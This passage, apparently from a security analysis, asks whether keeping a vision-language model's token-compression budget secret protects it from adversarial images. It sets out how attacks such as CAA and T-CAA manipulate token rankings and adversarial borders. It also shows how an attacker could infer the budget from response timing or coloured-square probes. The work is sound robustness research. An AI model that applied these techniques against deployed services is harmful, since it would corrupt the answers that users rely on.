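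An attacker's access determines which attacks they can run, but the strength of their attack depends on which one they choose and how well they tune it. The inequality between informed and uninformed attackers compares the best attack at each level of knowledge, so it doesn't determine whether CAA beats CIRA. Anyone with the access CAA requires could also have run CIRA. The proper ceiling for that attacker is the accuracy that remains after choosing the most harmful available attack for each question, including attacks that don't use the extra access.

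The objection is right that an attack with full knowledge can fail for reasons unrelated to the model, but that does not make budget-unaware tests more convincing evidence of robustness. After any failed attack, the tester has to ask whether the search was good enough. If the attacker did not know K, the tester also has to ask whether knowing it would have made the attack succeed.

### Claims about a particular attacker

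A defender may reply that they meant to claim only that outsiders who don't know K can do limited damage. This claim is legitimate, and it may be the one that matters to some operators, but the defender still has to test it with strong attacks. The fourth sample sentence was a claim of this kind, and it failed because VEAttack was not the best attack available to someone without K.

The defender also has to specify what the attacker can do. In the example with two possible budgets, the uninformed attacker fails half the time only if they have a single try. An attacker who can upload two images can send perturbation A and then perturbation B, and one of them will work. An attacker with only one image may also succeed by waiting. If the operator lowers K whenever the system is busy, an attacker whose image works only at small budgets can submit it again at a busy hour.

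As with any restricted threat model, the defender then has to explain why K stays unknown and for how long. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that owners often customise compression, which is a good reason to think an attacker will start out without K. It doesn't show what would stop the attacker from finding it. An operator would need to say where they store the setting, who can read it, whether it is the default in published code, and whether the model's answers or response times reveal it.

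A complete claim might read: "Customers who can upload ten images a day and cannot see our settings did not lower accuracy below 40% with VEAttack, CAGE or CIRA. We change the token budget every week, and we estimate that finding it would take them a month." If someone found the budget in an afternoon, the 40% figure would no longer reflect what customers can do, even with the same attacks.

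## How much an attacker gains by knowing the budget or the mechanism

Published tests on LLaVA contain enough figures to estimate roughly how much more effective attacks could become if an attacker learned the secret token budget K. There is less evidence on how much knowing the compression mechanism helps, partly because researchers have seldom built an attack for one compressor and compared it fairly with a general attack.

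### What knowing K is worth

The value of knowing K is the average robust accuracy under the best single attack for all budgets minus the average under attacks tuned to each budget:

V = min over attacks a of [ average over K of R_a(K) ] − average over K of R_K(K)

Here R_a(K) is the accuracy under attack a when the model keeps K tokens, and R_K(K) is the accuracy when the attacker has tuned the attack to the same K. The theoretical inequality between informed and uninformed attackers compares the best possible attacks, whereas V compares attacks that someone has run.

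Before designing CAGE, Zhang, Liu and colleagues changed VEAttack so that it distorts only the tokens with the most encoder attention, and varied the number of tokens it targets. They tested each version on LLaVA with VisionZip at three budgets. The table gives robust accuracy on VQA-v2 in percent. The last column holds averages calculated from the other three.

| Tokens the attack targets | Model keeps 192 | Model keeps 64 | Model keeps 16 | Average |
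|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 55.7 | 53.5 | 49.7 | 53.0 |
| Top 192 | 50.7 | 48.8 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Top 64 | 53.2 | 48.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Top 16 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 53.6 |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues do not calculate V, but it can be calculated from their figures if the three budgets are equally likely. The matched attacks leave accuracies of 50.7%, 48.7% and 44.4%, which average 47.9%. The best single attack targets the top 192 tokens and leaves an average of 48.3%. Knowing the exact budget therefore lets an attacker lower average accuracy by about 0.3 points more.

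An attacker who ignores compression and distorts all 576 tokens leaves 53.0%. Distorting only the top 192 gains the attacker 4.7 points, so nearly all of the informed attacker's advantage comes from concentrating on important tokens rather than from knowing how many the model keeps. The 4.7 points may also overstate what an attacker gains by learning that a model compresses its tokens. CAGE, which also concentrates on important patches, beat VEAttack by 6.4 points on this benchmark when LLaVA kept every token, so an attacker might concentrate on them without knowing about compression.

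The result depends little on the assumption that the budgets are equally likely. The attack on the top 192 matches the matched attack at K = 192 and is weaker by 0.1 points at K = 64 and 0.9 points at K = 16, so V cannot exceed 0.9 points however often the operator uses each of these budgets.

V could be larger for a more resourceful attacker. Someone who knows K could try several attacks on a copy of the model and keep the most harmful one for each image. The experiment did not include such an attacker.

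### Announcing the budget

The same table describes a game in which the operator chooses a column and the attacker chooses a row. The operator wants the number where the row and column meet to be high, and the attacker wants it to be low.

K = 192 gives the highest accuracy in every row, so the operator should choose it whatever the attacker does. An attacker who expects this will target the top 192 tokens, and accuracy will be 50.7%. Neither side can do better by changing its choice alone, so this pair of choices is an equilibrium, and 50.7% is the value of the game. The operator loses nothing by announcing K = 192, because no other budget, and no secret mixture of budgets, gives more than 50.7% against the attack on the top 192 tokens.

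An operator could still choose the mixture that makes keeping K secret as useful as possible, which is 16 tokens about 81% of the time and 192 tokens the rest. V then rises to 0.7 points, but average accuracy under the best single attack falls to 46.3%, 4.4 points less than the operator would get by announcing K = 192.

One objection is that K = 192 does well here partly because the model is more accurate with more tokens in the first place. Clean accuracy is 73.4% with 192 tokens, 69.3% with 64 and 63.2% with 16. Suppose the operator instead wants to minimise the number of points lost to the attack. K = 16 then looks best, and an operator who announces it loses at most 18.8 points. Secrecy could reduce this loss by no more than 0.3 points, because an attacker who targets the top 64 tokens takes at least 18.5 points at every budget. (The small loss at K = 16 isn't much of an achievement.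 Accuracy under the matched attack is 44.4%, and the model gets 44.3% without any picture.)

Operators also compress tokens to save computing time, which the table leaves out. An operator may have to drop to 16 tokens at busy hours even though 192 would be safer. Hiding the switch from an attacker who targets the top 192 tokens would preserve up to 0.9 points of accuracy during those hours.

### A bad guess can cost ten points

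Attackers who guess K badly do much worse. When the model keeps 192 tokens, the attack on the top 16 leaves 60.4% accuracy. That is 4.7 points more than the attack that ignores compression leaves and 9.7 points more than the matched attack leaves, so a tester who used only the top-16 attack would overstate the model's robustness.

Overestimating the budget does the attacker little harm in this experiment. If the attacker targets 192 tokens and the model keeps 16, those 16 are normally among the 192, so the attack still reaches them all, though with less force. But an attacker who targets 16 tokens when the model keeps 192 leaves 176 of the surviving tokens untargeted, and the model can often answer from those.

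A secret budget provides the 9.7 points of protection only against an attacker who assumes K is small without testing other values. Others can download LLaVA and VisionZip, run the same experiment and see that the attack on the top 192 works well at all three budgets.

CAGE distributes its attack over a range of budgets, and the choice of range has a similar effect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested four ranges with VisionZip on VQA-v2. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

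| Range the attacker assumes | Model keeps all 576 | Keeps 192 | Keeps 128 | Keeps 64 | Keeps 32 | Keeps 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–64 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| 16–128 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 44.3 | 45.4 | 43.3 |
| 16–192 | 49.4 | 46.5 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| 16–384 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 45.8 | 44.7 |

At each of the five compressed budgets, the range from 16 to 192 is within 1.1 points of the best of the four ranges. It leaves an average accuracy of 44.1%, while an attacker who could pick the best range for each budget would leave 43.7%. This 0.4-point difference is close to the 0.3 points from the first experiment.

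A range that is too low again weakens the attack. With 192 tokens, the range from 16 to 64 leaves the model with 6.2 points more accuracy than the best range does. Here a range that is too high also weakens the attack, by up to 3.8 points at K = 32, so aiming high can hurt the attacker more than the first experiment suggests.

These figures do not fully measure the value of knowing K, because each of the four ranges covers more than one budget. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also chose the range from 16 to 192 after seeing how it performed, which makes it look slightly better than a range chosen in advance.

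Even correct information about K can weaken an attack if the attacker uses it badly. When the model keeps 64 tokens, the range from 16 to 64 describes K more precisely than the range from 16 to 192, but it makes the attack 2.6 points weaker. The survival probabilities probably explain this. A token with rank 40 is certain to survive at K = 64. Under the narrow range, its estimated survival probability is only 24/49, or 0.49, so CAGE gives it little weight. Under the wider range, the estimate is 152/177, or 0.86. An attacker who knew that K was exactly 64 should give equal weight to the top 64 tokens.

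### What 1,000 questions can show

A difference of 0.3 points is three questions in a thousand. The usual formula for the standard error, the typical error that comes from drawing one random sample rather than another, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. With p near 50% and n = 1,000, it is about 1.6 points. If testers drew separate samples for two attacks, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

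The ten points lost by a bad guess are well outside this error. The 4.7 points gained by concentrating on important tokens are only about twice the error, but the gain is similar at all three budgets (5.0, 4.7 and 4.4 points). The 0.3 points gained by knowing the exact budget could easily be chance. The experiment makes a very large K unlikely, but the true value could be a point or two higher.

A paired comparison would give a more precise answer. The tester runs both attacks on the same questions and counts only those on which the outcomes differ. If b questions fail only under the first attack and c only under the second, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly

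√(b + c) / n

Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, 13 fail only under the matched attack and 10 only under the general one. The difference is 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.5. If the counts are 103 and 100, the difference is still 0.3 points, but the standard error is 1.4. Readers can't tell which case applies from the totals that Zhang, Liu and colleagues report. If the attacks disagreed on 5% of questions, a tester would need about 22,000 questions for a difference of 0.3 points to be twice its standard error. Repeating each attack from several starting points would also help, since the attacks start from random noise.

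The calculation covers one model, one compressor and one benchmark at ε = 2/255, so a larger sample alone would not make the result more general. TextVQA may give a higher value, because its answers often depend on a few patches, so it matters more whether the attack hits the right ones.

### The same K under another compressor

An attacker can't work out from K alone which tokens survive. In Li and colleagues' tests with K = 64, VisionZip keeps 54 tokens by attention and merges the others into ten. PruMerge keeps 63 and adds one merged token. VisPruner chooses 32 by attention and 32 for diversity. An attacker who knows that K is 64 but not which compressor is running still doesn't know whether the token ranked 40th by attention will survive.

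DivPrune is a useful test because it ignores attention, which CAGE uses to predict the tokens that will survive pruning. The table averages the LLaVA results of Zhang, Liu and colleagues over budgets of 16 to 192 tokens. CAGE's lead is how many more points it lowers accuracy than VEAttack does.

| Benchmark | Accuracy under CAGE, DivPrune (%) | Accuracy under CAGE, other four compressors (%) | CAGE's lead, DivPrune | CAGE's lead, other four compressors |
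|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 36.0 | 34.4 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| TextVQA | 21.0 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 11.6 |
| VQA-v2 | 46.9 | 44.7 | 6.0 | 8.7 |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, CAGE's lead is 6.3 points with DivPrune and 8.5 points with the others. CAGE thus seems to lose about a quarter of its advantage when it assumes the wrong mechanism. The contrast is most striking on TextVQA, where DivPrune has lower clean accuracy than the others (48.3% against 51.4%) but higher accuracy under attack. On VQA-v2 with only 16 tokens, the difference disappears, and accuracy under CAGE is about 42.9% in both cases.

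To measure how much an attacker gains by knowing that the model runs DivPrune, someone would have to build an attack for DivPrune and compare it with CAGE. The 2.2 points don't measure that gain. An attack for DivPrune is conceivable because DivPrune works only on the encoder's output, so an attacker who has the encoder can compute which tokens it keeps. The attack might gain more than 2.2 points, or DivPrune might be harder to attack.

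### Attention or norms

VisionZip ranks tokens by attention. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues made CAGE rank them by the norm (the size) of an internal vector instead, accuracy at K = 64 was 60.6% rather than 43.0%. This 17.6-point difference probably doesn't measure how much an attacker gains by knowing how the compressor scores tokens.

But the norm version is almost as far behind, by 15.8 points (65.2% against 49.4%), when the model uses all 576 tokens and there is no compressor to predict.

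Subtracting the difference without compression leaves 1.8 points at K = 64 and 2.9 points at K = 192 that might come from the mismatch with VisionZip. At K = 32 and K = 16, the difference is smaller than without compression, so subtraction gives a negative number. At these two values of K, the attention version leaves the model close to its accuracy without a picture, which limits how far the two versions can differ. The experiment is good evidence that attackers should rank by attention, but they can learn that from any public copy of the model.

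### One image against several compressors

Compressors differ a lot in how well they withstand the same image. Yan and colleagues tested FATA with 192 tokens on their TextVQA questions. Accuracy fell from 84.5% on clean images to 60.4% with PruMerge, but only from 89.1% to 83.3% with VisionZip. The losses with VisPruner and FlowCut were similarly small. Li and colleagues also found PruMerge the most vulnerable of the four compressors they tested.

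This matters to an operator choosing a compressor. An attacker may not gain much from learning which one is running, because the information helps only if it changes what the attacker does. On LLaVA, CIRA caused the highest rate of compression-specific failures in all 48 combinations of compressor, benchmark and budget that Li and colleagues tested. An attacker choosing among VEAttack, CAGE, CAA and CIRA to cause such failures would have picked CIRA every time, without needing to know the compressor.

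On Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, knowing the compressor would help an attacker a little, because CAA beats CIRA against FastV but not, on average, against the other three compressors. If all four are equally likely, an attacker who always uses CIRA achieves a failure rate of 15.3%, while one who knows the compressor and uses CAA only against FastV achieves 16.7%. Counting only these two attacks, knowing the compressor adds about 1.3 points, and only an attacker with access to the language model could get this gain.

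These attackers choose among existing attacks, most of them designed to work against many compressors. An attacker who builds an attack for one mechanism from the start may gain more.

### CAA, an attack built around one mechanism

CAA, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026, targets compressors like FastV, which rank visual tokens inside the language model by the attention they receive from the text. The attacker knows which layer the compressor acts at and what share of tokens it keeps.

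Zhang, Zhang and colleagues first checked what makes compressed models fragile. They added random noise to images and then forced the compressor to use the token ranking from the clean image. Most of the lost accuracy came back, although the tokens themselves were still noisy. They concluded that the damage came mainly from the ranking, and designed CAA to attack it:

1. Run the clean image and the question through the model up to the compression layer, and rank the visual tokens there.
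2. Allow changes only in the patches whose tokens rank lowest, so that the important content stays intact for the uncompressed model.
3. Change those patches so that their tokens outrank the important ones, with the least informative tokens at the very top.
4. Push the content of the promoted tokens away from the original, so that they give the language model as little help as possible.

The third step works on pairs of tokens. For each pair of an unimportant token with score s_low and an important one with score s_high, the attacker tries to reduce the loss

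−log σ(s_low − s_high), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The loss is 2.13 if the unimportant token trails by 2 and 0.13 if it leads by 2. The comparison is essential because a compressor that keeps the top-ranked tokens responds only to their order. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues raised the scores of unimportant tokens without this comparison, the attack destroyed 17% of the compressed model's accuracy, down from 67%.

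The attack's success is the gap in retained accuracy between the uncompressed and the compressed model. On POPE, the attack lowers LLaVA's accuracy from 97.75% to 91.96% without compression, so the model retains 94.1% of its accuracy. When FastV keeps 20% of the tokens, accuracy falls from 88.42% to 36.33%, and the model retains 41.1%, a gap of 53 percentage points.

With an attack tuned to each retention rate, the gap on the same benchmark grows from 29 points when the model keeps half its tokens to 77 points when it keeps a tenth, so stronger compression makes CAA more harmful. These results don't measure how much an attacker gains by knowing the rate, because the attacker knew it each time.

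### When CAA's settings are wrong

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tested CAA when the attacker had the wrong budget. They tuned it to retention rates of 50%, 30% and 20% and tried it on models that kept between 20% and 70% of their tokens. The attack stayed strong when the model kept no more tokens than the attacker had planned for, because the tokens it promoted then dominated those that were kept. When the model kept more, it also kept clean tokens, which diluted the attack. The experiment with VEAttack showed the same asymmetry, so an attacker who is unsure of the budget should again plan for a large one.

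The layer seems to matter more. For LLaVA on POPE with compression at layer 2, the gap was 0.70 when the attacker targeted layer 2 and 0.41 when the attacker targeted layer 8. The wrong layer cost the attacker 29 points, or about two fifths of the effect. (The matched gap here is larger than the 0.53 for the same model and benchmark at the default settings, so the two layer results are best compared only with each other.)

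An attacker loses the 29 points by making one particular mistake. The benefit of knowing the layer can't be larger than that in this test, because an uninformed attacker could have targeted layer 8 and lost no more than 29 points. The benefit may be much smaller if a single attack can work at several layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recommend that an attacker who doesn't know the settings change more of the unimportant patches and target later layers. They think promoted tokens are then more likely to keep a high rank wherever the compressor acts.

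### The transfer version

The transfer attack, T-CAA, is for an attacker who has neither the model nor its compression settings. The attacker has to compute the perturbation on a substitute model, which may treat different image patches as unimportant than the real model does. T-CAA avoids this problem by adding a border around the image. The border contains nothing that could help answer a question, so it is unimportant to any model.

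The attacker fills the border with copies of one small pattern that attracts attention, and adds copies of a second pattern to the picture itself to make its content slightly less prominent. Because the attacker doesn't know the settings, they optimise both patterns for layers 1 to 11 at once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose these layers by listing compression designs consistent with a rough estimate of the average retention rate, which an attacker might get from documents or response times.

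That average leaves many designs open. In a language model with 32 layers, a compressor that keeps 30% of the tokens after layer 2 has an average rate of

(2 + 30 × 0.3) / 32 = 34%

A compressor that keeps 20% of tokens after layer 8 and 10% after layer 16 keeps an average of 35% across all layers. When the attacker used LLaVA as the substitute for LLaVA-NeXT, T-CAA produced a gap of 17 points with the first design and 29 points with the second.

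Across designs and pairs of models, the average gap was 30 points. The gap was almost the same whether compressors scored visual tokens by the attention from the last word of the prompt, as T-CAA assumes, or from several words. In six comparisons, T-CAA's average gap was 29.8 points against the first kind of compressor and 28.9 points against the second.

### Why the two versions cannot be compared directly

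White-box CAA has an average gap of 47.6 points and T-CAA one of 30.0 points. It is tempting to subtract and conclude that full knowledge of the model and its compression is worth 17.6 points. But the two attackers were allowed different changes to the image:

| Test | Largest change to a pixel value | Where |
|---|---|---|
| White-box CAA | 32/255 | least important patches |
| T-CAA | 255/255 | added border |
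| T-CAA | 16/255 | original picture |

A bound of 255/255 lets the attacker paint anything on the border, which makes up about 30% of the patches in the enlarged image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the border would look like a natural margin, but adding one is a different kind of change from one that people can hardly see. T-CAA therefore gives the attacker less knowledge but more freedom than the white-box attack does, and the 17.6 points reflect both differences.

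The border clearly helps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried a version of T-CAA without it that changes the patches the substitute model considers unimportant, as white-box CAA does with the real model. With LLaVA as the substitute for Qwen2.5-VL, the average gap over three designs was 18.9 points for this version and 30.9 points for the version with the border. For a compressor that keeps 20% of the tokens after layer 2, the version without a border reached 24 points on POPE, while the white-box attack reached 84 points on the same model and setting. This comparison is closer to fair, but the white-box attacker also knows the model's weights, so the difference still doesn't measure only the value of knowing how the model compresses its tokens.

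The same caution applies when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compare T-CAA with two attacks that only send queries and observe the answers. They could change pixel values by at most 32/255 and send 600 queries. Their gaps on POPE were below 10 points, compared with 39 for T-CAA, but unlike T-CAA, they had no border to paint on.

Attacks with the same perturbation bound may still differ in other ways. Yan and colleagues gave CAA and CAGE the same bound of 2/255 on LLaVA. The compressed model answered 24.7% of questions wrongly under CAA and 75.6% under CAGE, even though CAGE's attacker knows less. But CAA is also meant to keep the uncompressed model's answers correct, while CAGE isn't, and all four compressors in the test choose their tokens before the language model, a setup CAA isn't designed for. To measure how much an attacker gains by knowing the mechanism, a tester would have to compare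 an attack tuned to the actual compressor with the best single attack tuned to several, keeping the attacker's goal, access to the model and perturbation bound the same.

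## Whether a token budget can serve as a key

The token budget K would make a poor key, even if an operator declared it the one secret that Kerckhoffs allowed the defender. A key has to be random, large, easy to replace, independent of the design, and secret while the system is in use, and a near guess must not help an attacker. K is easy to replace, because an operator only has to change one number, but it does badly on the other requirements. A budget that changes with the load is a harder case.

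### Seven and a half bits

CAGE's attacker considers 177 token budgets, from 16 to 192. If all are equally likely, the secret budget has about 7.5 bits of entropy (log₂ 177). Researchers usually test only five budgets in this range (16, 32, 64, 128 and 192), and a choice among those has 2.3 bits. Even if the token budget K could be anything from 1 to 576, it would have only 9.2 bits. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need some 10²² years to try them all.

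Trying every budget on a live service would be cheap. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, a thousand images of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels cost about $5.18 with Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, an attacker could send one image for each of the 177 budgets for about 92 cents, plus the cost of the text. (Claude serves here only as a guide to prices.)

A short secret can be enough if the attacker gets few tries, but limiting tries protects a token budget less well than a bank card's PIN. A PIN has 10,000 possible values, so a thief who gets three attempts before the bank blocks the card succeeds 0.03% of the time. Three attempts would find the right budget 1.7% of the time if there were 177 equally likely budgets, and 60% of the time if there were five. An operator also can't count wrong guesses at K the way a bank counts wrong PINs, because a failed attack looks like an ordinary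 photograph that the model has described correctly.

The number of possible keys matters only if a wrong guess fails, but an attacker can use the same image against many token budgets. In the experiment with VisionZip and VQA-v2, the attack on the top 192 tokens came within 0.9 points of the matched attack at all three budgets tested. An attacker who accepts this gap needs only one image, so the secret provides log₂ 1 = 0 bits of security. To come within 0.1 points at each budget, the attacker needs two images, one aimed at the top 192 tokens and one at the top 16, so the secret provides log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

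An operator could make the secret larger by hiding K along with the rest of the compression settings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues list the settings an attacker should expect from a compressor inside the language model. It compresses at up to three layers, spaced at least four layers apart. The first retention rate is one of nine values, and the rate then roughly halves at each stage, to a minimum of 10%. In a model with 32 layers, these rules allow nearly 20,000 configurations, or about 14 bits.

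This is still small for a key, and one image again works against many configurations. T-CAA targets layers 1 to 11 at once, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues estimate covers over 80% of the plausible configurations with an average retention rate between 10% and 40%. They tested the same attacked images on 23 configurations. The gap in retained accuracy between the uncompressed and compressed models ranged from 14 to 52 points, so the configuration affects the damage, but none of the 23 stopped the attack.

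### What a random budget would cost

A cipher works equally well with every key, so its users can choose one at random, but the token budget K affects how well the model answers. The table gives percent accuracy on clean images from the LLaVA tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues.

| Tokens kept | VisionZip, VQA-v2 | VisionZip, TextVQA | VisPruner, TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 73.4 | 56.9 | 58.2 |
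| 128 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 56.5 |
| 64 | 69.3 | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| 32 | 68.4 | 49.3 | 49.2 |
| 16 | 63.2 | 45.8 | 38.2 |

An operator who runs VisionZip and picks one of these five budgets at random each day would average 69.3% on VQA-v2, 4.1 points less than with 192 tokens every day. With VisPruner on TextVQA, the loss would be 6.9 points. The loss would affect all users, even when nobody attacks. In the experiment with three budgets, hiding K could preserve at most 0.9 points of accuracy under attack.

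Newer models can be even more sensitive to the token budget K. Qwen2.5-VL with VisPruner scores 62.8% on TextVQA when it keeps 72 of its 144 tokens, but only 42.4% when it keeps 36. With DivPrune, the same change lowers accuracy by less than a point, so how much accuracy a random K loses depends on the compressor.

K also affects speed. With about 100 text tokens, LLaVA's language model needs roughly two and a half times as many operations to read the prompt at K = 192 as at K = 16. Operators therefore choose K based on their hardware, how long their customers will wait and the accuracy they need, and an attacker can follow the same reasoning. If an operator will accept a loss of at most three points from the uncompressed model's 74.5% on VQA-v2, only 192 and 128 qualify among the five budgets in the table, which leaves the attacker one bit to guess. Compressors like the original PruMerge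 compute the number of tokens from the image, so the attacker doesn't have to guess it.

The best argument for using a token budget as a key is that an operator can randomise K within a narrow range with little loss of accuracy, but this would probably add little security. VisionZip's accuracy on VQA-v2 varies by only 1.3 points between 128 and 192 tokens, a range that contains 65 values, or about six bits. These budgets are so similar that an attacker's image tuned to one of them should work about as well against the others. For a wrong guess to weaken an attack, the operator has to include budgets that are far apart, and those reduce accuracy or speed for users.

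The same problem limits what an operator gains by replacing K after a leak. An attacker's old images continue to work after the change, whereas a stolen cipher key can't decrypt messages encrypted with its replacement. Images tuned to 192 tokens lose almost none of their effect if the operator switches to 64. Only a switch from a very small budget to a much larger one would greatly weaken the old images, and the attacker can respond by making new ones.

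Being able to change K quickly is still useful in an emergency. CAA does little harm to the uncompressed model, so an operator who notices such an attack could switch compression off until it ends. This would help even if the attacker knew about the switch, so its usefulness doesn't make K a key.

### Near misses

With a good cipher, an attacker whose key is wrong in a single bit learns nothing about the message. To show how much an attacker loses by guessing K wrongly, the table gives each attack's reduction in VQA-v2 accuracy as a percentage of the matched attack's reduction at the same budget. The percentages are calculated from Zhang, Liu and colleagues' figures for LLaVA with VisionZip.

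| Attacker aims at | Model keeps 192 | Model keeps 64 | Model keeps 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 192 tokens | 100 | over 99 | 95 |
| Top 64 tokens | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Top 16 tokens | 57 | 65 | 100 |

Although these guesses are wrong by a factor of three or more, most achieve about nine tenths of the full effect, and the worst achieves more than half. A cipher would be useless if a randomly chosen wrong key revealed half the message.

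T-CAA, which attacks a different kind of compressor, also works when the attacker guesses the token budget wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues computed its images for a retention rate of 40% and tested them on models that kept fewer tokens. The attack did more damage as the guess became less accurate. With LLaVA as the substitute for LLaVA-NeXT and compression at layer 2, the gap was 17 points when the target kept 30% of its tokens, 44 points at 20% and 51 points at 10%.

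A secret layer would be somewhat more like a key than a secret budget is, because a wrong guess about the layer weakens the attack more. White-box CAA lost about two fifths of its effect when it targeted layer 8 and the compressor acted at layer 2. But most of the effect remained, and an attacker can see from the model's answers that the guess was partly right. They can then try another layer and use whichever works better.

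### What providers publish

Model providers don't treat the number of tokens per image as a secret. The figures below come from Google's *Media resolution* and *Vision understanding*, OpenAI's *Images and vision*, Anthropic's guide, and *How many tokens per image?* by Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies.

| Model | Visual tokens per image | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|
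| Gemini 3 and 4 | about 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 | a setting for each image, 1,120 by default |
| Gemma 4 | at most 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 | a setting |
| Claude | at most 1,568 or 4,784, depending on the model | one token per block of 28 × 28 pixels |
| GPT-5.5 | at most 2,500 or 10,000 patches | one patch per block of 32 × 32 pixels, and a detail setting |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 144 for 336 × 336 pixels, 1,369 for 1,024 × 1,024 | image size |

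Anyone can work out, for example, that Claude divides a 1,000 × 1,000 pixel image into 36 × 36 = 1,296 visual tokens. With Gemini, the developer who sends the image also chooses the setting for the token budget, so an attacker who is the developer can choose the budget.

An outside attacker doesn't see which token level a company chose for its app. If the four levels were equally likely, the choice would be a two-bit secret. But Google recommends the 1,120-token level for most image analysis, and many developers probably leave the default alone. If 85% of apps use that level and 5% use each of the others, the choice has only about 0.85 bits of entropy.

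Gemma 4 also merges tokens. It averages each 3 × 3 group of neighbouring image patches into one token, so a budget of 280 tokens allows up to 2,520 patches. This compression method and its list of budgets are public. The method doesn't rank patches by importance, so an attacker doesn't need to predict which ones are kept.

A wrong guess might weaken an attack more here than it did with VisionZip, because Gemma 4 resizes the image to fit the budget, and resizing can blur a finely tuned perturbation. In the LLaVA tests, K changed while the image stayed the same size, so they may understate the effect of a wrong guess when the budget changes the resolution. The attacker would still be choosing among five published values.

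### Billed tokens and kept tokens

Most of the figures in the table count the tokens an image is converted into before the language model processes them. These published counts are separate from the K of an internal compressor. A provider could drop three quarters of those tokens at the model's second layer, as FastV can, without changing the documentation or the bill.

OpenAI can bill an image for many more tokens than it has patches. An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has 1,024 patches. OpenAI multiplies this number by 1.62 for GPT-5.4 mini and by 2.46 for GPT-5.4 nano, so the same image is billed as 1,659 tokens with one model and 2,519 with the other. An example in OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* uses a multiplier of 1.2, which gives 1,229 tokens. These numbers determine the price and don't reveal how many tokens remain inside the model.

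A provider can also run a public model without disclosing every processing step. In the Google developer forum thread *Preprocessing of hosted gemma-4-26b-a4b-it*, legion1 asked how Google's servers resize images for a Gemma 4 model and what token budget they use. legion1 was told that the server-side image processor "isn't exposed" and that developers should consult the public Gemma 4 documentation. An outsider can't confirm from this reply that the servers follow the documentation exactly, but the documentation gives an attacker a very good first guess.

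Operators who use open-source software start from public defaults. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has a setting for the share of video tokens to drop, which is off unless the operator changes it. For one of its pruning methods, vLLM also publishes the function that converts this share into a number of tokens. With a pruning rate q, the method aims to keep

(1 − q) × total tokens

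but at least one per frame. For 32 frames of 196 tokens each and q = 0.75, that is 1,568 of 6,272 tokens. An attacker who learns q can calculate the rest. These settings apply to video, and an operator who prunes still images needs other software, but there too an attacker would begin with the defaults.

Changes to defaults can also be public. In *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280 to 1120*, lucianommartins proposed a higher default budget in the online repository for one version of Gemma 4 and listed the exact lines to change. Anyone could read the old and new values and the reason for the change, which was to encode images at a higher resolution.

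A closed service can keep the token budget K of an internal compressor hidden from people who only read its documentation and bills. This is the best objection to the claim that K is already public. However, employees who know the setting could still leak it, and customers might infer something about it from using the service.

### Timing and test images

Compression is meant to save time, so it is likely to show in response times. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could estimate the average retention rate from public documentation or from a few latency measurements that compare compressed with uncompressed inference. They don't test how accurate the estimate would be, and customers of a closed service may have no way to switch compression off for the comparison.

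The token budget can have a large effect on response time. *Efficient Video Sampling* (2025) describes a method that drops parts of a video that stay the same from frame to frame. Dropping 75% of the tokens cut the time before the language model's first word by up to a factor of four. The difference is smaller for single images, because the user's text makes up more of the prompt. With 100 text tokens, LLaVA's language model needs about 1.8 times as many operations to read the prompt at K = 192 as at K = 64. Between K = 64 and K = 65, the difference is about 0.6%, which an attacker would hardly notice over the internet.

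An attacker who can't switch compression off could time text-only prompts of various lengths and find which one takes as long as a prompt with an image. They would have to allow for the time the vision encoder takes, which doesn't depend on K if the compressor acts after the encoder. Network delays and other customers' requests add noise, so the attacker would have to average many measurements. Suppose two budgets differ by 10 milliseconds and single response times have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The attacker would then need about 200 measurements of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error.

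An operator can hide the difference in response time by delaying every answer until a fixed time has passed. This gives up the faster answers that compression was supposed to provide, but the operator still saves computing power and can serve more customers.

The model's answers may reveal K too. Suppose a service uses VisionZip with a public encoder. An attacker could paint a small coloured square on an image, use the encoder to calculate that patch's attention rank, and ask the model what colour the square is. A correct answer suggests that the patch was kept, so K is larger than its rank. The attacker then tries a square with a higher or lower rank. If every answer were reliable, eight questions would find one budget among 177, because each answer can halve the range.

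Real answers would be less reliable. VisionZip merges the patches it doesn't keep, so some colour may get through. Neighbouring tokens may also carry traces of the square, and the model may guess. An attacker would have to repeat the questions and might get only a rough range, but that is all an attack like CAGE needs. Limits on suspicious queries might stop an attack that needs thousands of them, but a few dozen questions about coloured squares would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

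Attackers may not bother to find the exact token budget, K. If knowing it improves an attack by less than a point, using one image that works across the whole range of budgets is easier. An operator whose K has never leaked therefore can't conclude that secrecy is protecting the model.

### A budget that changes with the load

The hardest case for this verdict is a closed service that lowers K automatically when many customers are online. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe such systems, but they cite research papers for the practice and don't name a commercial service that uses it. Suppose the service also bills by image size and hides differences in response time. No employee can leak the budget for an image submitted tomorrow, because nobody knows it yet.

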